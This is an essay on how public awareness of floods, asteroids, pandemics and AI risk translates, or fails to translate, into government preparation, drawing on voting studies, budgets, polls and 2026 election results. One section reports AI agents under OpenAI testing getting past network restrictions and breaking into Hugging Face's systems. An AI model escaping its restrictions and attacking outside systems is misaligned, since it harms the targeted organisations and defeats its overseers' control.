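Governments have repeatedly faced floods, asteroids and pandemics, and anyone can look up what they spent. This makes it easier to test whether awareness leads to preparation for these dangers than for nuclear war or AI. But politicians have a reason to neglect preparation even when it is good value.

### The politician's arithmetic

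Suppose a disaster that would cost 50,000 has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and a measure that costs 100 a year would halve the loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is 250 a year. The measure would save half of that, 125 a year, which is 25 more than it costs, so it is worth buying.

A politician with a four-year term calculates differently, because the disaster has only about a 2% chance of happening in that time. If it doesn't happen, the politician has spent 400 with nothing to show for it, and a rival can call the money wasted. If it does, the measure works, but voters see the loss of 25,000 and not the further 25,000 they were spared. Cancelling the measure would free 400 for something visible, usually with no bad consequences before the next election.

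Politicians have more reason to prepare for a rare disaster if voters reward the preparation itself, as they might reward a mayor for opening a fire station before a fire. Researchers have tested whether American voters do this.

### What voters rewarded

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 counties. Healy and Malhotra separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They analyzed changes within each county over time, controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the incumbent party's previous vote.

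The president's party did better in counties that had received more relief. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was close to zero and precise enough to rule out a gain as large as the one associated with relief.

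Preparedness was still good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra dollar spent on it reduced disaster damage by about $7 within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Given their margin of error, the long-run figure could be very roughly $3 to $28. Further projects would probably achieve less than the most urgent ones, but even $3 would be a good return. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

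Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters think only about the months before an election, as the word "myopic" suggests. Spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term. The only explanation with some support was that people like to receive money themselves. Voters rewarded payments to individuals but not relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so it isn't clear whether voters would reward a grant to strengthen their own roof.

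Voters may not have noticed the preparedness spending, which never exceeded $1.59 per person over three years, excluding firefighting grants aimed mostly at terrorism. One programme that made preparation more visible may have done better with voters. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities up to $1 million each for Project Impact, which brought local businesses and leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to the Democrats, who held the presidency, in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways.

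### Do politicians misread voters?

The main challenge to this pessimism is *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which points out that Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted, not what they wanted. A voter may value prevention but never learn that the president funded any.

In 2021, researchers surveyed 2,932 American adults, explaining the difference between prevention and relief and warning that more spending might require higher taxes. When asked which the government should put first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A follow-up survey of 2,104 people in 2023 found the same strong preference, though support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points.

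Respondents also rated an imaginary governor running for re-election who, depending on the version, had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, or refused to do so. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

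Gilens and colleagues compared their survey results with real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 referendums on disaster prevention on general election ballots, and voters approved nine of them (82%). Over a similar period, voters approved 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on these ballots. The sample is small, and supporters timed some of the votes to follow a disaster, but voters would have rejected more of these measures if they disliked paying for prevention.

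Both studies could be right. Survey respondents knew what the governor had done, whereas real voters have to find out, and journalists are more likely to cover a rescue than a drain repair. The hypothetical governor also had no opponent attacking the tax rise. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the researchers, tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has bipartisan support and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. Many proposals would not meet all three conditions.

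Politicians may underestimate public support for disaster preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the same study showed that state legislators wrongly thought their constituents cared more about relief. When respondents learned what their state spent, they wanted it to spend about six times as much on each. Because they wanted similar increases for both, this result doesn't show which they would prioritize.

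More recent election studies give mixed results. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* examined California's temporary bans on insurers dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire. The bans did not affect support for incumbents overall, but incumbents gained modestly where people had previously had little trouble with their insurance. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, studied a programme in Mexico City that helped households withstand water shortages. The positive result implied by their title fits Healy and Malhotra's finding about individual benefits, since a household can see what it has received.

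### How long a disaster holds attention

A visible disaster could make preparation politically popular for a while. Birkland studied how such "focusing events" affect the political agenda by comparing earthquakes and hurricanes in the United States. Seismologists and engineers had organised around proposals for reducing earthquake damage, and they pressed for them after each earthquake. Hurricane preparation had few such advocates, so after hurricanes Congress talked mostly about relief. In Birkland's account, attention rises sharply after a disaster and then falls, and what gets done in between depends heavily on who has a proposal ready.

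California's experience with flood control shows how a disaster elsewhere can create an opening for action. In January 2005, experts called the risk of flooding in the Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but no large-scale action followed. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In November 2006, after supporters cited Katrina on the ballot, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 64% of the vote overall and 67% in Los Angeles County, where most of the work would bring no direct benefit.

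The chance to act on public concern didn't last long, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The difference between the questions exaggerates the fall but can't explain all of it. The government had begun improving the city's defences after a hurricane in 1965. It was due to finish in 1978 but still hadn't when Katrina struck.

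Most disasters don't create even a brief opportunity to improve preparedness. Healy and Malhotra found that federal relief rose with the damage in a county, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. Personal experience may not help much either, since Gilens and colleagues found that exposure to a disaster did not predict people's views on prevention.

Evidence from Germany supports the same conclusion. JOP Blog's *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action* describes surveys of more than 600,000 people before and after the 2021 floods. Being in a flooded area had almost no effect on concern about climate change. Support for the Green Party rose nationwide but fell back within weeks, while incumbents who promised money for reconstruction gained votes. Voters' gratitude for help can last longer. After the Elbe flooded in 2002, the government's response gained the incumbent party 7 percentage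 points in affected areas, according to a summary by PoliSciData. A quarter of that gain remained in 2005, and none by 2009.

Spending can continue after voters have lost interest. *Municipalities' budgetary response to natural disasters* (Morvan, 2022) studied thousands of French municipalities and found that their spending stayed higher for about ten years after a disaster. Their debts also rose, so some of the money may have gone to repairs rather than to preparing for the next disaster.

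### Asteroids

Scientists asked for a search for dangerous asteroids before most people had thought about them. In March 1989 an asteroid about 300 metres wide passed the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. Congress asked NASA to study the problem, and in 1992 a group of astronomers proposed an international network of telescopes, which NASA did not build.

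In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. During the impacts, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to have NASA plan a catalogue of all large comets and asteroids near the Earth. The comet clearly affected the timing of the vote, but astronomers had already proposed the catalogue, and NASA took another four years to adopt a firm target.

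It is harder to tell what led NASA to set a target for finding asteroids in 1998, because several possible causes came within months of each other. In March, astronomers announced that a large asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028, and withdrew the warning a day later. *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet, opened on 8 May. On 21 May, NASA told Congress that it would find 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. *Armageddon* opened on 1 July, too late to have prompted the target, though its publicity had begun earlier. The films may have made it easier for NASA to adopt the target, but the plan was close to what astronomers had already asked for.

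NASA was still spending only about $4 million a year on the search in 2009, and by around 2010 astronomers had found roughly 90% of the large asteroids. Spending then rose to about $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014.

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the blast and broken glass injured more than 1,000 people. The explosion can't explain the first increase in spending, which came earlier, when the Obama administration was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid. The White House asked for the second increase two months after the explosion, as part of the asteroid programme that the forums in Phoenix and Boston later discussed. Officials had probably settled most of that request before February, though the explosion must have made it easier to defend in Congress.

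Spending reached about $150 million in 2019, largely to pay for a spacecraft that would test whether a collision could deflect an asteroid. The test succeeded in September 2022. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but it did not provide enough money, and astronomers had found fewer than half by the deadline.

### Pandemics

American spending on pandemic preparation has risen after each alarm and then fallen. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million in preparedness grants for 2002. In 2005, as bird flu spread in Asia, President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and Congress approved about $6 billion over the next year. Bush had read a history of the 1918 influenza that summer, so the book may have mattered more than any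 campaign. Congress approved more emergency money for swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014.

The regular grants shrank between these emergencies. Health departments received about $675 million for 2020, and funding for a similar hospital programme had fallen from $515 million to about $275 million. Covid-19 then killed over a million Americans, and Congress spent trillions of dollars, almost all of it on treatment, vaccines and economic relief.

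In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress never funded the plan. A law passed in December 2022 created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but by 2023 the grants to health departments were only about $735 million, less than half their 2002 value after inflation. In August 2025 the Trump administration began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

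| Danger | Annual spending before | Visible event | Annual spending after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids (NASA's search and defence work) | About $20 million (2012) | Chelyabinsk, February 2013 | About $40 million (2014) and $150 million (2019) |
| Pandemics (grants to health departments) | About $675 million (2020) | Covid-19, from early 2020 | About $735 million (2023) |

These results are the opposite of what we would expect if awareness were enough. Everyone knew about Covid-19, while an asteroid has injured a large number of people only once in modern times. The public still wanted preparation, too. In the 2021 survey by Gilens and colleagues, a majority of even the most sceptical groups said the government should have spent more before Covid-19 on preparing for such a pandemic.

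The asteroid budget was much easier to increase because it was tiny and detecting asteroids doesn't restrict anyone's freedom. By 2021, pandemic measures had become partisan, and the government had just borrowed heavily for relief. The two budgets aren't strictly comparable, since the grants pay for staff every year and much of NASA's increase paid for one mission. The grants also don't include government spending on vaccines and laboratories. But Congress's refusal to fund the $65 billion plan suggests that pandemic preparedness as a whole fared no better than the grants.

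### Approval without priority in New Zealand

New Zealand is one of the countries most likely to survive a nuclear winter, so its government has unusually good reasons to plan for one. Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, report a 2024 survey of 1,012 adults there. Of these, 66% supported specific government plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and 60% supported a dedicated commission or agency to monitor the risks. Only 8–15% were opposed, and left and right showed no major differences. Trust in scientists was the strongest predictor of support.

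Kerr and colleagues describe a country whose government plans for earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and severe space weather but, despite public awareness, remains poorly prepared for the worst global disasters. The country's farms, for example, could feed the population but depend on imported fuel.

As in the polls on nuclear weapons, respondents could approve of a plan without ranking it above hospitals or housing. About a quarter were neutral or unsure, which Kerr and colleagues suggest could reflect low awareness or more immediate concerns, though they measured neither. They propose citizens' assemblies and focus groups to find out how people weigh this planning against other demands, which a minister would need to know.

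The survey still leaves governments with one less excuse for doing nothing, since a plan is cheap to write and would offend few people. But a government may gain little from writing one as long as almost nobody would change their vote over it.

### What moves officials

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies or campaign groups. The interviews took place in late 2019 and 2020, as Covid-19 was emerging.

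Most interviewees doubted that governments would act in time. A government adviser, interviewed in late 2019, recalled that the United States had rethought its homeland security only after the attacks of September 2001, and feared the world would treat pandemics the same way. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies found it very hard to get steady funding. The agencies' everyday work concerns the health of the whole population, and governments treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions.

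Several interviewees blamed short-term incentives, but one thought the problem was partly that lawmakers lack time and attention, and compared them to "single parents with three jobs". If that is right, a ready-made proposal that takes an hour to understand may do more than another warning. Wording also matters. If a health ministry asks for money for "preparedness", the treasury will ask what the word means and what return the money will bring. One interviewee avoided the term "global catastrophic risk" because it scared senior leaders, and preferred "tail end risk mitigation".

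One success involved no public awareness. A lobbyist persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention. The aide changed a few words in a directive, and a significant sum went to research on ethics. According to the lobbyist, the member didn't really understand or care about the issue.

Public pressure is not among the four main themes that Nathan and Hyams drew from the interviews. Where it comes up, it can work against preparation for a global danger. A UN health security specialist said that in a crisis governments would put their own citizens first, whatever agreements they had signed, because voters would punish them otherwise.

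The interviewees work inside institutions and may overrate what insiders can achieve. Sixteen interviews, arranged partly through personal contacts, also can't show what most officials think. But their account fits the budgets, since people close to government helped considerably to secure both American asteroid spending and the influenza funding of 2005.

### The cost of sounding the alarm

People who might warn the public face the same odds as politicians. Somebody who warns that a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in the next four years will probably look wrong when the four years are over, even if the estimate was correct.

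In ten studies with more than 5,000 participants, the psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large disasters. They feared that if nothing happened, others would see them as alarmist and blame them for wasted resources. Local policymakers and AI researchers showed the same reluctance. People were more reluctant when they would be the only one to give the warning, or when there was no objective evidence of the danger. Caviola and his colleagues suggest that experts should be able to give warnings anonymously.

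Anonymity would protect the expert, but voters and ministers may reasonably give less weight to a warning from someone they can't identify or question. A joint warning might work better, since it spreads the blame and still lets people judge who is speaking. The astronomers issued a collective report in 1992, and infectious disease specialists warned of a pandemic for years before 2020, so not all experts are too reluctant to speak. Reluctance may matter more among officials, who have careers to protect and usually more influence over budgets.

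### When awareness has worked

Awareness has most clearly led to preparation when there was a recent, visible event, a cheap and specific remedy, and an agency ready to carry it out. Californians voted for levees 15 months after Hurricane Katrina. There was a defined list of works, and state and federal engineers were available to do them. The comet that hit Jupiter gave astronomers an audience for a survey that cost a few million dollars a year, and NASA already employed people who could run it.

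"Cheap" has to mean cheap relative to what people are willing to pay after the event, because $4.1 billion is a lot of money for levees. Two decisions, on levees and asteroids, are also a thin basis for a rule, and it is easy to pick out conditions after seeing which efforts succeeded. Still, the failures fit the conditions reasonably well. The search for smaller asteroids had a specific target and a willing agency, but there was no new disaster in 2005 and the search got too little money. Covid-19 was highly visible, but the proposed remedy cost $65 billion and ranged from vaccines to ventilation, and many voters no longer trusted the agencies that would have carried it out.

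## How AI risk reached voters, and what governments did

The first prominent warnings about advanced AI came from experts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which made it harder to dismiss the danger as a fear held only by outsiders.

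Governments reacted before most voters did. In autumn 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Neither followed a mass campaign. A film may have played a small part in Biden's order, as *The Day After* may have with Reagan. At Camp David, Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, and an aide later said it had given him more to worry about.

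Public awareness grew more slowly. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who mentioned AI or something similar, such as robots, rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The group calls its method rough, since it surveyed only 300 people, recruited online, and some gave careless answers. The last increase is too large for chance alone to explain, but someone who lists AI third may still think extinction very unlikely.

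In 2025 the demands became more radical and drew a wider range of supporters. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a bestseller that September. The statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, came out a month later. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of AI, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Employees added their own letter in July 2026.

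Street protests have stayed small. About two dozen people came to a rally in San Francisco in September 2026 (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). In October, a nationwide protest called for a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). On 14 November, the group Stop the AI Race held rallies in about twenty cities to ask Presidents Trump and Xi for a treaty banning superintelligence. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reported about 150 people in San Francisco, where several placards carried the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and about 100 in Paris. Even if every city had matched San Francisco, the total would have been about 3,000, far short of the crowds that the nuclear Freeze drew.

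### AI agents break into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Campaigners had warned for years that AI could act against its developers' wishes, and the attack was a real example, although it was far from a catastrophe.

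The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits the definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and alarming, but few people could see any damage, and the details came out over several weeks. Most people noticed no change in their own lives. An oil spill or a flooded city, by contrast, has pictures and obvious victims.

The attack did give legislators something specific to work on. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists two bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Another bill would have a federal agency write security standards for organisations that use agents. Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, before the attack. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model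 that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Its supporters had a proposal ready when the attack happened, like the earthquake experts Birkland studied.

The incidents had no obvious effect on the size of protests. The two dozen people in San Francisco gathered two months after the attack. In London, more than 300 people marched in February, before the attack, and "hundreds" marched in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. These counts are too vague to rule out some growth, but the incidents didn't create a mass movement.

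It's harder to say how they affected public opinion. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too fast. In a June poll for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), before the attack, 56% of likely voters were already more concerned than excited about AI. The questions were different, so the higher number in September doesn't show that concern had risen.

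### A widespread fear that few people rank

The clearest evidence that voters can worry about AI without making it a priority comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI in their top two.

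Together, the three figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is about one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two did not think extinction likely, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs. These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but politicians who hear from a voter worried about AI shouldn't assume the worry is about extinction.

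The title of Jain's article overstates the result, because people can rank AI low and still care about it. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggest that the danger of AI remains theoretical to people who don't see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could move quickly after a crisis. Jain cites as a precedent the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, which hurt Republicans more than expected from earlier polls.

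Large majorities agree with almost any demand for AI safety. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% said companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. Neither question involved a tradeoff. Support for a temporary ban on more powerful systems depended on the alternative the institute offered. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 66% chose standards and 21% the ban, but 63% chose the ban over no regulation.

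### What the exit polls measured

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres (the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI) "crucial" to their vote for Congress. Another 33% called them a "major" factor. Other accounts of the poll say the question was about AI and data centres together.

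The question joined the two subjects, so it can't measure fear of catastrophe. Voters could have answered "crucial" because they were angry about an electricity bill, had lost work to AI, feared extinction, or liked AI and wanted more data centres.

Voters could also call as many issues crucial or major as they liked. Roughly nine in ten said corruption was a major factor, and about the same share said so of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026), compared with 56% for AI and data centres. When voters had to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

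Other polls that made people choose between issues also ranked AI low. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank wary of regulation, cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which under 1% said AI and data centres mattered most to their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, the subject ranked tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change.

| Date (2026) | Subject of the question | Result |
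|---|---|---|
| May–June | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% thought so |
| May–June | The voter's two most important issues | 6% included AI |
| October | The most important issue in voting for Congress | Under 1% chose AI and data centres |
| November | How much AI and data centres mattered to the vote | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |

These answers are compatible because AI and data centres were one of many reasons people voted as they did, but the main reason for very few voters. The exit poll can't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

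The networks' figures may not be independent of each other either. In 2025, SSRS conducted a single exit poll for CBS News, CNN, NBC and three other news organisations. If they shared a poll again in 2026, one network's figure would not confirm another's.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters had their most direct influence on AI through local votes on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals.

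Public opinion had turned against data centres within a year. In September 2025 the public was evenly split, with 44% in support, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By August 2026, 75% opposed having one in their community, according to a survey by the news site Heatmap cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

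Without public concern, there would have been almost no measures of this kind. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of them, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies, who opposed the measures, outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in making the gap look large, but the results would be striking even if it were much smaller.

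Much of the opposition began before the summer's incidents, so they don't explain the votes well. Capital B traces the national movement largely to Memphis, where Black-led environmental groups challenged pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. AI company employees and safety researchers did not lead the opposition. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Unlike the fear of extinction, these complaints were about visible local harms that a town government could address.

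Some evidence suggests that unease about AI itself added to the opposition. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with rules on AI safety, security and jobs, 38% chose the ban. None of those rules would make a data centre quieter or reduce its water use, so perhaps a third of the people who wanted a ban objected partly to unregulated AI. Some of them may just have preferred the option that sounded like a compromise.

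The measures do little to limit the most powerful AI. Some are outright bans, including those in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, which 76% and 77% of voters supported, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But many apply only to projects above a certain size, commonly 25 megawatts, or for a limited period, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Companies can also build elsewhere, and the Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. If enough communities refused data centres, the shortage of computing power might slow AI development, but 40 local measures are far too few to cause such a shortage.

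Public pressure also changed what some politicians did before the election. In 2025 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, a Republican, said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The state shut down its automatic permit system after the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who said his pause was "in name only".

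Exit polls suggest that the Democrats owed their victory in the US midterms more to discontent with President Trump and the economy than to data centres. CBS News (2026) found that most voters disliked Trump's tariffs and his war with Iran, and that voters who said the economy was bad backed Democrats. One investment analyst, however, told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Data centres may have made a difference in close races such as the Ohio Senate contest, where Sherrod Brown made them a central issue.

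The results show the limits of campaign money. Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, though not all of that was about AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI political action committees struggled to turn their spending into victories. Their candidates might have lost by more without the money.

### State laws in California and Illinois

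California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed another a year later, which allows a rough comparison. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they didn't. Polls generally found majorities in favour, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress.

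He then asked a group of academics for advice. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise safety concerns. It demands much less than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it, and leading companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily.

Both bills had public support, but only one became law. The second bill's milder terms, the academics' report and support from a leading company better explain the difference. A transparency law might well have passed in 2025 even with little public concern, because it required little of the companies. Public concern may have helped keep the issue on the agenda after the veto. Voters in San Francisco elected Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, to Congress in 2026, so his persistence evidently didn't end his political career.

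An Illinois law from August 2025 deals with a more familiar harm. It bans the use of AI to provide therapy but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work. The state's association of social workers supported the law. Its members had professional knowledge of the harm and an interest in keeping AI out of their work. Legislators could probably have passed the law without wide public concern, because an organised profession wanted it and few people in Illinois stood to lose. It is therefore weak evidence on whether fear of losing control of AI can produce a law.

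### Trump's resistance and the White House accord

President Trump has mostly resisted public demands for regulation. According to the Associated Press, he regards AI as critical to global competition and the American stock market. In December 2025 he signed an order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, contrast the order with a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Axios reported that Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

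Public concern affected how Trump could act. If voters and state officials had been indifferent in July 2025, Congress might have passed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Trump's executive order has some of the same effect but is easier to undo, because a later president can revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's.

Trump and Abbott were both Republicans who had promoted AI, and both governed while opposition to data centres was growing. Abbott changed his policy, at least on paper, while Trump defended the industry. One difference is that Abbott was running for re-election and Trump can't run for president again. Abbott could also pause permits in one state without slowing AI nationally, so re-election may not explain why they responded differently. But the comparison fits the idea that politicians respond most to pressure from voters who can soon remove them.

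Two weeks after his remark about guardrails, Trump signed the voluntary accord with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The incidents gave the companies a reason to accept outside auditors. Several of their leaders had also said that governments could play a crucial part in supervising AI, and the White House already preferred cooperation to regulation. These could have led to some kind of agreement even if voters had been calm.

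Public concern better explains the timing and the publicity. The signing came five weeks before an election, when nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Officials and companies could have organised audits quietly, but that would not have shown voters that anyone was acting. The accord may also have been meant to prevent stronger laws, much as one of Reagan's aides once recommended "freeze language". Nobody outside the White House can check this yet, because the kind of private records that helped historians of the Freeze aren't available for 2026.

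### Persuading members of Parliament in Britain

Campaigners in Britain concentrated on legislators. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, briefed MPs and members of the House of Lords individually on the risk of human extinction from AI. It also gave the public a template message to send to their MP. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

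This is an efficient way for a small group to reach the formal agenda, because it needs a few hundred conversations rather than a million marchers. A politician who has signed a public statement may also find it awkward to vote against it later. A letter from a constituent can help persuade a busy MP to meet.

Before it won the election of July 2024, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. When ControlAI's campaign passed 100 supporters seventeen months after the election, the government still had not introduced a bill. Newspapers reported that ministers had delayed it partly to stay close to the Trump administration. The British government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, so even backbenchers who agree with one another can't easily pass a law without the government's support. Dutch campaigners for the nuclear ban treaty similarly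 won over parliament but not the government.

ControlAI probably led more parliamentarians to speak publicly about extinction, but it is much less clear whether it changed Britain's AI policy. The promise of binding rules came before most of the campaign, and pressure from Washington may have mattered more than pressure from MPs. Another group, Pause AI UK, organised the November march in London to demand a pause, but the march was too small to threaten any MP's seat.

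### Congress after the midterms

Democrats promised a wave of AI legislation once they took control of Congress in January 2027, as AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported. Some proposals deal directly with catastrophic risk:

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency existed.
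- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and let the government order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- A revised FRONTIER Act would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build their own successors.

The House also has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some obstacles have nothing to do with public opinion. Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own authority. Congress also hasn't settled whether federal rules should override state ones.

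The first measures to advance addressed concerns other than losing control of AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Amid growing anger over chip sales to China, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

Trump could veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if all members vote. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, they would need 60 votes to end a filibuster in the Senate. Popular bills on electricity or chips might attract enough Republicans to override a veto. A ban on superintelligence would be much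 harder to pass, unless more of the voters who fear extinction make it a condition of their support.

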